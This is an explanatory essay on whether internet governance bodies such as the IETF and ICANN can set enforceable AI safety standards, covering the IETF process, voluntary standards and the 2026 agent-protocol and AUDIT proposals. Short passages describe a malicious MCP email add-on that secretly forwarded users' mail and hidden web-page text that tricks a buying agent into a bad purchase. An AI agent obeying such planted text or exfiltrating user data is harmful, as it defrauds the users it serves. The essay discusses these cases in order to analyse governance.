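# Can multi-stakeholder internet governance bodies set enforceable AI safety standards?

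## How internet governance bodies make rules, and what "enforceable" means

In multi-stakeholder internet governance, companies, engineers, civil society groups and sometimes governments make the internet's technical rules together, with no one group in charge. Organisations that work this way decide how computers find one another, how they exchange data and how web pages are built. They have done so largely without treaties or statutes, and some people now want to govern artificial intelligence the same way. But an AI safety standard would have to bind companies that may not want to follow it, and internet governance bodies have rarely had to force anyone to comply.

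### Four bodies and their powers

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that looks after the internet's address system. That system includes the Domain Name System, which lets people type a website's name instead of a string of numbers. ICANN coordinates top-level domains, such as .com and .org, and allocates blocks of numeric addresses to regional registries.

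The US government originally paid for some of this work through research contracts. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the Domain Name System, and private groups formed ICANN the following year to take it over, according to *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016). The department retained some control through one contract with ICANN, which covered the central registry tasks and had American officials review each change to the master list of top-level names. Lawrence Strickling, the Commerce official responsible, called that role largely clerical. He had a reason to play it down, because he was defending its abolition before a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed the handover. He also told the senators that other governments had cited American stewardship when they demanded that the United Nations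 take over. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to intervene, as he announced in his *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016).

ICANN now answers to a community that ICANN (2016) described as businesses, technical experts, academics, civil society, governments and individual users. This community can reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Governments sit on a committee that advises the board. The board can reject the committee's advice, but needs a 60 per cent vote to do so if no government objected to it.

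*Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, the opening article of ICANN's bylaws, bars it from regulating services that use internet names and addresses, or the content those services carry, outside its work on the address system. A chatbot on a website is such a service, so ICANN would probably have to amend its bylaws before it could attach safety conditions to an AI model. ICANN also has no regulatory authority from any government. Its power comes from agreements, mainly its contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names.

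The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the shared rules of format and procedure that let machines from different makers exchange data. It has no members. Anyone may join a mailing list and argue, governments have no formal role, and a committee of randomly selected participants chooses the leaders, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI. Only individuals take part, according to *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004), which the organisation adopted, but technology companies pay some of them to do standards work full time (Bucknall et al., 2026).

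Alvestrand also said the IETF should not try to lead where it lacks the competence to make sound standards and cannot gather it. Its participants know networks, and they have begun to discuss how AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) should communicate, but most of the expertise on how language models behave lies elsewhere.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, which runs on top of the IETF's protocols. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, founded it in 1994. Its standards cover topics such as the styling of pages and their accessibility to disabled people. Companies, universities and other organisations pay to be members, and their representatives do most of the drafting alongside invited experts. The public may comment. The W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations and does not penalise browser makers that ignore them.

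The UN Secretary-General has convened the Internet Governance Forum every year since 2006 so that governments, companies, engineers and campaigners can discuss internet policy on an equal footing. The forum sets no standards and has no power to make binding decisions. Advocates can win support for a rule there, but another body must adopt it.

### From draft to RFC

Of the four, the IETF has the method people most often propose to copy, and the development of TLS 1.3 illustrates it. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check which site it has reached. In August 2013 Eric Rescorla, an engineer who later edited the TLS 1.3 specification, laid out a wish list for the new version, according to Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* (2018). Its aims included making connections faster, encrypting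 more of the opening exchange between the two machines, and removing obsolete features.

An idea of this sort gets a proper hearing once somebody writes it up as an Internet-Draft. Anyone may post one. A draft has no formal standing, and it expires if its authors leave it unchanged for six months, under the rules that Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out. (Their text, an update of the existing rules, is itself still a draft.)

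The draft then needs a working group, which is an open mailing list with a charter and one to three chairs. The IETF lays out the remaining steps in its training slides for new participants:

- The chairs ask the group whether to adopt the draft. If it does, the group takes control of the text.
- The group revises the draft until the chairs think it ready and issue a last call for objections.
- An area director, one of the senior engineers who supervise a field of work, reviews the draft and may send it back.
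- The whole IETF gets a last call of its own.
- The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists of the area directors and the IETF's chair, ballots on the draft. A member can block it by entering a "discuss", an objection that the authors must resolve before the text goes any further.
- The IETF publishes the result as an RFC. The letters stand for Request for Comments, a name that survives from the informal notes of the internet's first designers.

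The existing TLS working group started on version 1.3 in April 2014, and the IESG approved the 28th draft in March 2018, with eight members balloting "yes" and five "no objection", according to TechTarget's *TLS 1.3 update is finalized with encryption upgrade* (2018). The IETF says the group worked with cryptography researchers on the drafts. On 10 August 2018 the IETF published *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) as RFC 8446, which it has since replaced with a revision, RFC 9846.

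Until a draft reaches the IESG, the group decides by rough consensus. It must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector, and nobody counts votes. The IETF teaches newcomers in its slides that a hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against may be, because the group weighs objections by their technical merit rather than by how many people repeat them.

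A party that loses under the IETF's rough consensus has no veto. It can appeal on the ground that the process was closed or technically incompetent, and otherwise it can decline to use the standard. Banks objected to TLS 1.3 because it removed an older method that some of them used to inspect encrypted traffic inside their own networks. They raised their concerns late in the process, and the IETF approved the draft anyway, "ignoring those calls", in the words of The SSL Store's *The IETF has FINALLY published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* (2018). The SSL Store sells website certificates and plainly favoured the new version. "Ignoring" may be unfair, because the working group could have weighed the objection and rejected it.

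Anyone else can also decline to use an IETF standard. Alvestrand defines a standard as a description of how to do something, for those who want to do it, and says this does not imply "any attempt by the IETF to mandate its use" or to police it. The IETF asks only that a firm claiming to follow the standard do so properly. It also tells outsiders that "in no way does the IETF control, or even patrol, the Internet".

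The words "must" and "required" appear throughout IETF documents, but the obligations are conditional. Salz and Bradner define a required specification as one that a system needs for minimal conformance, and give the Internet Protocol as an example for systems that use the internet's core set of protocols. An engineer can build a network on other principles without breaking any rule, but its machines will have trouble communicating with everyone else's. Bucknall and colleagues accordingly attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, in which each user gains more from a protocol as more people adopt it. The IETF has no other way to succeed, and *TLS 1.3* (2019), its review of that protocol's first year, gives deployment and use as a measure of success.

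### Three kinds of safety rule

People who talk about AI safety standards often have quite different rules in mind.

An interoperability standard is a specification that lets separately built systems work together. The leading example in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common format for using outside tools such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues report that MCP already supports more than 170,000 tools. MCP has existed for less than half the time TLS 1.3 took to go from first draft to publication.

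A process requirement specifies steps a developer must take. For example, before releasing a model, a developer might have to let outside testers try to make it assist a cyberattack, and publish what they find. A company that runs the tests and reports the results honestly has complied in full, even if the model it releases is dangerous.

A behavioural requirement limits what a model itself may do or how often it may fail, whatever the model is connected to. For example, it might require that no more than one of every 10,000 attempts to extract instructions for making a nerve agent yields usable ones.

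Internet governance bodies have worked almost entirely on interoperability standards. These standards can improve safety, for instance by letting a website check whose agent is requesting access. But someone can follow them correctly and still do harm, as a fraudulent shop does when it uses TLS. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP add-on for sending email that gained users' trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying their messages to an outside server. It could do this without departing from the MCP format.

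### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable when its content is testable, someone can detect a breach, and whoever breaks it faces a consequence they cannot easily avoid. Content is testable if a conformance test (a procedure for deciding whether a product meets a standard) could give the same result no matter who runs it. Legal force is not required, so a private rule may be enforceable, while a statute that nobody checks for compliance is not.

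TLS 1.3 is enforceable against faulty implementation, but those who don't adopt it face little penalty. If one machine makes an error in the opening exchange, the other detects it and the connection fails. Some firewalls and similar equipment mishandled the new protocol. Its designers made allowances for such equipment, but TechTarget reported that non-compliant products remained incompatible and needed revision. A website owner who preferred to stay with TLS 1.2 could do so without losing visitors whose browsers still accepted it.

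Some of MCP's safety language is even harder to enforce. Its specification says users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". No test can establish that a user has understood, and the protocol's maintainers leave the matter to the developers of each application. Even a detectable fault may carry no penalty. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of the remote, access-controlled servers tested, 96.6 per cent had a flaw in how they registered the software connecting to them. The maintainers moved to a different method in November 2025, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. The protocol imposed no consequence on server owners who left the flaw in place.

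A firm that breaks a rule can face consequences from four sources. The first is self-interest, where the firm loses something it wants, such as compatibility or customers. The second is contract, where the firm has promised to follow the rule and the other party can sue or end the deal if it doesn't. The third is gatekeepers, who can refuse to connect, host, display or supply those who break a rule. The fourth is law, under which a public authority can impose fines or issue orders.

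All four helped spread HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Bucknall and colleagues trace its history. The IETF standardised HTTPS in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Payment pages had switched early because the card industry required merchants who signed up to take cards to use encryption. For other sites, certificates cost money and were notoriously hard to install, so self-interest was too weak until a service called Let's Encrypt made them cheaper and simpler to obtain. Browser makers, acting as gatekeepers, began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. The US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

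Bucknall and colleagues conclude that HTTPS became widespread only after the last three of these changes. The three came within a few years of each other, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much each contributed. None of the pressure came from the IETF, which had published the standard but could not impose it.

Those who want AI safety rules disagree about what would make developers comply and which rules the internet bodies are fit to write. Some think voluntary multi-stakeholder standards can govern AI, because developers will have their own reasons to adopt them and their customers and partners will insist on it. Others want the internet bodies to govern how AI systems connect to the rest of the world and leave the behaviour of models to someone else. Still others argue that a safety rule will bind an unwilling developer only if a public authority backs it.

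## The view that voluntary multi-stakeholder standards can govern AI

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), by two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, makes the fullest case for governing AI by voluntary standards. It proposes that open, multi-stakeholder bodies write the standards and that firms decide whether to adopt them.

Mueller and Yoo have several kinds of standard in mind. Some would specify how to test a model for robustness, security or bias. Others would give developers a common format for disclosing training data and known limitations, or set out how a company should respond when its system fails. Most of these are process requirements, though a bias test with a pass mark would be a behavioural one. Mueller and Yoo distinguish these standards from the many published lists of AI ethics principles, which they consider too abstract to guide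 anyone. They say a standard should be concrete enough for someone to check.

### Comparing real institutions

Mueller and Yoo think no institution, including a voluntary standards body, could be ideal, because the aims of an ideal system conflict. Such a system would answer to the public, draw on the best experts, give each industry precise instructions, keep up with the technology and catch violators cheaply. But public consultation makes a rule more accountable and also delays it. Detailed rules give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. The people who know most about AI often have interests that differ from the public's.

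The economist Harold Demsetz gave the name "nirvana fallacy" to the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. To avoid it, Mueller and Yoo look for the "second-best" option by comparing existing standards bodies with existing governments, including the delays and staff shortages of both.

This method is sensible, but its results depend on which institutions it compares. Mueller and Yoo say that a complete analysis would cover every combination of institutions, but that for reasons of space they mostly consider one alternative, traditional government regulation. So they give little attention to mixed systems, in which a private body drafts a standard and a law gives firms a reason to follow it.

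### Four advantages over regulation

Mueller and Yoo compare the two systems on four dimensions, starting with governance architecture, meaning who chooses the rules and how. If a regulator picks a poor technical rule, every firm has to follow it until the regulator changes it. Voluntary standards can compete, and firms can drop the ones that work badly. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, for example, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee and other browser developers set up the W3C after losing patience with the IETF's slow pace and "endless philosophical rat holes".

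A regulator could avoid picking technical rules by setting a target and letting firms decide how to meet it, as governments do with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo answer that AI's risks are too varied for simple measurements. But that is also a problem for their own proposal, because if an agency can't define a measurable target for a model's behaviour, a standards body may not be able to either.

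Their second dimension is expertise and participation. Government agencies struggle to hire AI specialists because a new PhD can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector. A few generalists wouldn't be enough, since medical diagnosis and driverless cars need different tests. A standards body can draw on the engineers who build these systems, and firms that helped write a rule may take it more seriously. Mueller and Yoo also want civil society groups to take part, because testing for bias requires judging how much discrimination risk to accept. They admit that large companies can dominate standards bodies, but point out that the same companies lobby regulators.

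Supporters of this view argue that voluntary standards can adapt faster than law, and they give two examples of law falling behind. The first is the EU's AI Act, which officials spent over a year drafting on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular use. They had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared. The second is the use of computing thresholds to identify risky models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a similar threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A few months after the veto, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing power. Several commentators said this would have made the bill's threshold obsolete before it took effect.

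However, standards bodies can be slow. The IETF took more than four years to produce TLS 1.3 after its working group began. Mueller and Yoo accept that these bodies recreate many of government's delays to be fair to participants, but they think private bodies are freer to change their procedures.

Their last dimension is scale across borders. A country's laws generally apply only within its borders, while a firm anywhere can adopt a published standard and build one product instead of several. Mueller and Yoo concede that governments could in principle harmonise rules more effectively by treaty, by removing conflicting national laws. But they expect talks on AI to do no better than those on privacy and data flows, which have repeatedly stalled.

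Supporters of this view also concede that most AI systems can function without worldwide agreement on protocols, which computer networks need to work as one network. This weakens the analogy with the internet. A developer can build a model to meet one country's requirements without affecting models elsewhere, so other developers have less reason to adopt the same requirements.

### How TCP/IP displaced OSI

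Mueller and Yoo's best example of a voluntary standard beating an official one comes from the internet's history. The internet moves data using two protocols, the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP). In the 1980s, most governments preferred a rival set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on OSI in 1977. OSI gained the support of IBM, the European Economic Community and eventually the US government, which had itself paid for TCP/IP, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. In 1988 the US Commerce Department required all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990 to use OSI. Almost every foreign government actively opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015).

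OSI's committees tried to write complete standards before anyone had built working versions. Computer engineers wanted each packet of data to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committees included both options, which made OSI bigger and more complicated. Delegates also argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

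The internet's engineers expected to see a proposal work before they approved it. In 1992 David Clark summed up their approach as "rough consensus and running code". *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) examines the origins of the phrase. Bucknall and colleagues report that by 1992 many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. The American and European mandates faded, and OSI survived only in a few niches.

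Mueller and Yoo conclude that a body that standardises safety measures before anyone has tried them may produce a standard that firms ignore, or that gives "only the illusion of safety". They also recognise that if the body waits, the public may suffer harm that an earlier standard would have prevented.

TCP/IP is weaker evidence for voluntary governance than it first appears, because the US government did a great deal to develop and spread it. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded its design and helped pay researchers to build it into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, before the IETF existed, ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected.

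TCP/IP also came from a less open process than OSI did. IEEE Spectrum attributes OSI's failure partly to its openness, which let any interested party join in and obstruct. TCP/IP's designers worked within a small community of ARPA contractors. Andrew Russell's *Open Standards and the Digital Age* argues that they had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department, according to a summary by Andrew Sullivan quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). By that measure, OSI looks more like a multi-stakeholder project than early TCP/IP does.

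Other accounts put less weight on procedure. In *OSI*, a reply to the IEEE Spectrum article, Chiappa (2013) stresses that TCP/IP already had users, and people wanted to join the network where they could reach the most others. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits private firms such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that were eager to connect their computers. This account is more consistent with Mueller and Yoo, but the buyers it describes were getting something they wanted.

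### Why a firm would accept a costly standard

Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards will impose costs without any immediate benefit to the firms that adopt them. Their example is a standard for reducing algorithmic bias, which might not increase a company's profits, at least in the short term. Firms could ignore such a standard, adopt it for show, or move to whichever standards body writes the weakest rules. Mueller and Yoo give three reasons to think firms will do this rarely, if at all.

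The threat of regulation is one incentive for firms to act first, since governments may impose something stricter if private standards look inadequate. Mueller and Yoo cite a study of corporate environmentalism by John Maxwell and others as evidence that such threats work. They advise governments to keep the threat credible by monitoring the industry and periodically reviewing whether to step in.

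But the threat of regulation works only if firms believe it. Mueller and Yoo note a sharp rise in hostility to regulatory agencies under the second Trump administration, and use it to argue for a system that costs the government less. The same hostility gives firms reason to doubt that regulation is coming. Monitoring also requires officials who can tell a strong safety standard from a weak one, and Mueller and Yoo argue that agencies struggle to hire them.

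Supporters of voluntary standards also point to laws that already apply to AI. An American company that uses AI to screen job applicants must obey employment discrimination law, and people injured by a carelessly built system can sue for negligence or under product liability law. Firms can use a standard to reduce those risks. If a firm is sued, having followed the standard may help show that it acted reasonably, though it won't decide the case.

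This is probably their best reply, because it doesn't require new legislation. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that existing law fits AI imperfectly and that courts are adapting slowly. A firm has much less to fear from a lawsuit when victims can't trace a harm to a particular model or can't show that its developer was careless.

Their remaining argument is about public backlash. Suppose companies leave a standards body for a more lenient one, and the academics, engineers and campaigners who stay write a stricter standard. Any company that chose the weaker standard would risk its reputation, and the outcry might lead to regulation. This scenario is hypothetical and assumes the public would notice which standard a company had chosen.

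The threat of regulation and the risk of liability depend on the state, and so does part of the force of a backlash. If governments and courts did nothing, a firm that rejected a costly standard would risk only its reputation and its customers. Mueller and Yoo want governments to enforce the commitments firms make, act against false claims of compliance and stop anticompetitive behaviour in standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary in the sense that no law requires firms to adopt them, but much of the pressure to adopt them would come from law.

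### ICANN as a model

Others hope to borrow from the way ICANN governs itself. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, analyses it using the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom identified eight principles behind arrangements that last:

- clear boundaries around the resource and who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
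- a say in changing the rules for those who live under them
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the community's right to govern itself
- layers of governance where the resource belongs to a larger system

Harré finds several of these at ICANN. It has formal constituencies with defined roles, lets affected parties help make policy, and holds open meetings and regular independent reviews. Its sanctions range from community pressure to the removal of board members. He also sees ICANN's adjustment to the end of American oversight in 2016 as evidence that such a body can adapt.

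Harré uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why escalating penalties matter. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves three. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

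Harré then adds a penalty of *λk* years for defecting, where *k* is the number of defections on a player's record and *λ* sets the severity. A player facing a cooperator now serves *λk* years for defecting, instead of none, and one year for cooperating. A player facing a defector serves 2 + *λk* years for defecting and three for cooperating. Once *λk* is greater than 1, cooperating means fewer years in both cases. If *λ* is 0.4, that happens when a player has three defections on record.

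The result depends on someone keeping an accurate record and on the players being unable to avoid the penalty. Harré's other example, the lobster fishery in Maine, meets both conditions fairly well. Fishers there know one another. They first warn an intruder, then interfere with his traps, then destroy his gear, and can finally shut him out of the fishing grounds. The ICANN sanctions that Harré lists fall on the people who run ICANN, not on companies that break its rules. An AI standards body that copied them could remove its own directors, but it would still need a benefit it could withhold from a developer that ignored its standards.

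Harré suggests pairing self-government with measures from the economist Daron Acemoglu, including compulsory transparency about algorithms and independent audits.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former member of ICANN's board, also combines the internet model with regulation. He belonged to the working group that wrote the definition of internet governance UN member states adopted in 2005. In *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, published on CircleID, he argues that three elements of that definition suit AI: all stakeholder groups take part, they share in making the rules, and they deal with technical and political questions together.

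But he thinks AI carries greater risks than the internet and can act with far more autonomy, as when a weapon picks out a person and decides to kill. He says the technical community could run the internet from day to day without much danger, but AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance". He cites Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI with cars and adds that brakes and steering wheels are regulated.

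## The view that internet bodies should govern connections, not model behaviour

Under a more modest proposal, the internet bodies would standardise only what passes between AI systems and the rest of the internet, such as requests, credentials and records of what an agent did. They would leave what happens inside a model to others. Few people argue for this position at length, but it is implicit in the work that IETF participants choose to take on.

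This view is clearest in a draft charter for a working group on agent protocols, which its backers presented in July 2026 in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026). The charter excludes "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics" and "behavioral security", such as stopping a model from hallucinating, or presenting false information as fact. The group could, however, write a protocol under which an agent asks its user to confirm an action. A model might still invent a departure time, but the user would have a chance to notice before paying for the flight.

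*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a similar distinction in the IETF's work on web crawlers, where one group is writing a format for publishers to state their preferences about AI use and another is working on how crawlers prove their identity.

### Reasons to stop at the connection

Under its mission statement, the IETF already has to stay out of fields where it lacks competence. Governing only connections is also more practical, because a server can check that a message has the right format and a valid credential without knowing anything about the model that produced it, but can't check the model's judgement in the same way.

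Another reason is that agents don't need to behave alike to communicate. In the IETF post *Agentic AI communications* (2026), one of the engineers behind the effort sees little need to standardise how people talk to their own agents, because each product does this differently. But an agent that books a restaurant table may have to deal with another company's agent. The two need a common way to find each other, exchange context, handle the user's credentials and bring the user back in before any payment.

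Some IETF participants want to go further. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion of behavioural security, according to the IETF's draft minutes (2026) of the July session. Bisht wanted a protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media, but did not expect it to solve deepfakes. *AGTP* (2026), an individual's proposal for an agent protocol, includes enforceable limits on the resources an agent may use and ways to confine it to part of a network.

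These proposals limit an agent from outside. The agentproto backers would do some of this too, through permissions that cover specific operations and change with the circumstances. A shop could then refuse an order above the buyer's spending limit, no matter how the agent came to place it. Such safety rules are useful and fairly testable. But they work only if someone foresees the danger and writes it into the permission, and if the harmful act passes through a service that checks. A model that explains to its user how to make a nerve agent, for example, needs no permission from an outside service.

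### What happened to agentproto

On 23 July 2026, the backers presented their charter at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, in a "birds of a feather" session, which *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (Wood, 2026) describes as a first community-wide discussion of possible new work. They proposed a standard protocol for starting and maintaining a session between agents, or between an agent and a tool, including voice and video. They also proposed a standard framework showing how the protocol would fit with existing IETF work on identity, permissions and data transport.

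At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. These were the results for six of them:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
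| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The room wanted a group but rejected its scope. The two results are compatible, because the slides asked about forming a group with a charter "based on" the draft. Nor does the vote on scope show that participants wanted rules for model behaviour. Bisht's is the only objection to that exclusion in the minutes, while many other speakers thought the plan was too broad or too vague. (The minutes are a draft that a chair compiled with an AI agent, and they treat speakers' names as provisional.)

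Stephen Farrell worried about passing complicated permissions from agent to agent when nobody had shown it could be done safely. He suggested dropping the framework and waiting for others to produce a working example. Brian Trammell said agents were just programs talking to each other, and wanted the group to find the smallest set of new features the agents needed. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should manage context at all, when the programs at either end could do it. Ted Hardie, by contrast, wanted to write the framework first.

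The show of hands did not create a working group. The chairs sent the results to a mailing list, where the IETF confirms consensus, and the area director invited changes to the charter. Only 42 people said they would implement the protocols (last row of the table). This may matter more in the long run, because an IETF standard that nobody implements has no force.

### Following a purchase

A separate IETF proposal, AUDIT, is about tracing what agents do. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which agent was at fault, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

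Under their design, each party would record its own part in the purchase. Suppose the user had set a limit of $400. The process might then go like this:

1. The user's instruction goes into an interaction record, along with any approval she gives later.
2. She gives her agent authority through OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. The grant covers one ticket costing up to $400, and it expires that evening.
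3. Her agent contacts the agency and presents a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The agency can check which agent is calling and turn away an impostor.
4. Her agent passes on part of its authority. A delegation record names both agents, what the second one may do and when its permission runs out. In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, an agent lets a helper send email for 29 minutes.
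5. If the user raises her limit, another record gives the old permission, the new one and the person who changed it.
6. The airline's system records the request that it received, which may differ from the one an agent claims to have sent.
7. All the records carry the same tracing number, so an auditor can put them in order and compare the ticket with the instruction.

If the auditor found that the user's agent asked for a cheap fare and the agency's agent ordered business class, the user would have good evidence for a claim against the agency. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two optional safeguards to make forgery harder. One is attestation, which gives evidence of what software produced a record. The other is an independent log that lets people add entries but not remove them.

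The records would establish who sent the agent, what authority it had and what it did, but not whether the purchase was safe. A seller might hide text on a web page that tricks the agent into buying a worthless ticket for $390. Every credential would still be valid and the price would be within the limit. Or a user might tell an agent to buy ingredients for a weapon, and the records would show that the agent followed its instructions.

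Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not solve "the alignment of the model behind the Agent", meaning whether the model's aims match what people want from it. It also can't deal with a service that refuses to keep records, or with operators who all collude. They designed it to prove afterwards what happened, and using the records to stop an agent midway is out of scope. Still, an investigator with records of many purchases could estimate how often a model makes a certain mistake, which would help anyone writing a behavioural requirement.

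Even tracing delegation is hard with today's tools. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing permission systems are designed for a single organisation and a few handovers, whereas agents may delegate to other agents repeatedly and across companies. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the AUDIT proposal, asked for guidance on delegation chains where one link uses a browser cookie or an ordinary access key instead of OAuth.

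The AUDIT proposal has moved slowly. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session in May as a step towards forming a working group. Thomas Fossati replied in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) that the proposal seemed to overlap a good deal with existing groups. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their design in September, and the proposal got its session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November.

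### Attribution and revocation

Identity and tracing standards contain no safety rules, but they matter for safety because it is hard to enforce anyone's rules against an agent without knowing who runs it. If an unidentified agent floods a website with fraudulent orders, the owner can block its network address, but the operator may switch to another. If the owner accepts only agents with verifiable credentials, she can refuse that operator's agents and may have someone to sue.

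The agentproto backers want each agent to have an identity separate from its user's. A bank could then revoke a faulty agent's access without locking the customer out of his account, and could tell from its logs whether the agent or the customer had made a transfer.

Speakers in Vienna pointed out difficulties. Pamela Dingle said it is easy to start a session and hard to revoke one, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, and that short-lived credentials don't identify a lasting owner. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership, to make legal liability clear, and said that the American Bar Association was interested.

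Domain names could be part of the answer, since companies keep them for years. One proposal, DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), would have organisations publish details of their agents in the Domain Name System, so that others could look them up as they look up a website. Another, the Agent Name Service, would combine names modelled on that system with digital certificates that let others check who holds each name. The Vienna meeting also had a session on finding agents, *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026). A participant writing in APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) imagined domain names, DAWN and agentproto as successive layers of an internet for agents, but called this an early vision that nobody had agreed on. A name of this sort would identify whoever controls the domain, but would not show that they are honest, since fraudsters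 can also register domains.

The gap is bigger if the aim is to bind AI developers, because these standards mostly identify the person or company running an agent, who may have had nothing to do with training its model. If a bank cuts off an agent for making unauthorised transfers, the operator loses access, but the developer may lose nothing, even if its model makes the same mistake for thousands of other operators. Attestation could help by showing which model was running, at least where the operator runs the model itself. But it is optional in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, and somebody would still have to decide what a developer owes when its model fails.

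### The privacy objection

The more reliably a website can identify an agent, the more it may learn about the person using it. Flanagan (2026), who writes about digital identity, raised this concern after the San Francisco meeting in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight. A person instructing an agent may reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that she is hiding from her employer. No company in the transaction needs to know all of this, but records linking the user's intentions to every later action could let someone piece it together.

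Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the danger is not merely theoretical. They suggest keeping conversations out of shared logs and storing only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original text. An agent could also use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt its tracing number so that only a chosen auditor could read it. They admit that a log entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when.

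Flanagan also points out, perhaps more helpfully, that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. For example, an airline needs to know that an agent is allowed to spend $400, but it may not need to know whose agent it is, at least until a passenger has to board.

These measures would make routine tracking harder, but investigations would then depend on whoever can reconnect the identifiers. If that is the agent's operator, it has an obvious reason not to cooperate when its agent has done something wrong. An independent auditor would have less reason to refuse, but would hold sensitive information about many people. Engineers can build either arrangement, and the choice is largely political.

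Identification would also serve purposes other than safety. Flanagan notes that agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements threaten some companies' business. A site that can recognise such agents could turn them away for that reason alone.

### Protocols from outside the IETF

Even for connections, the IETF is not the only body setting the rules. The most prominent agent protocol, MCP, came from Anthropic and spread to the rest of the industry before the IETF had a working group on agent communication. By April 2026, less than a year and a half after its release, MCP had a two-day conference in New York with more than 95 sessions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). When the foundation announced the programme in February, Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, said that firms competing on AI models were working together on the "plumbing" between agents.

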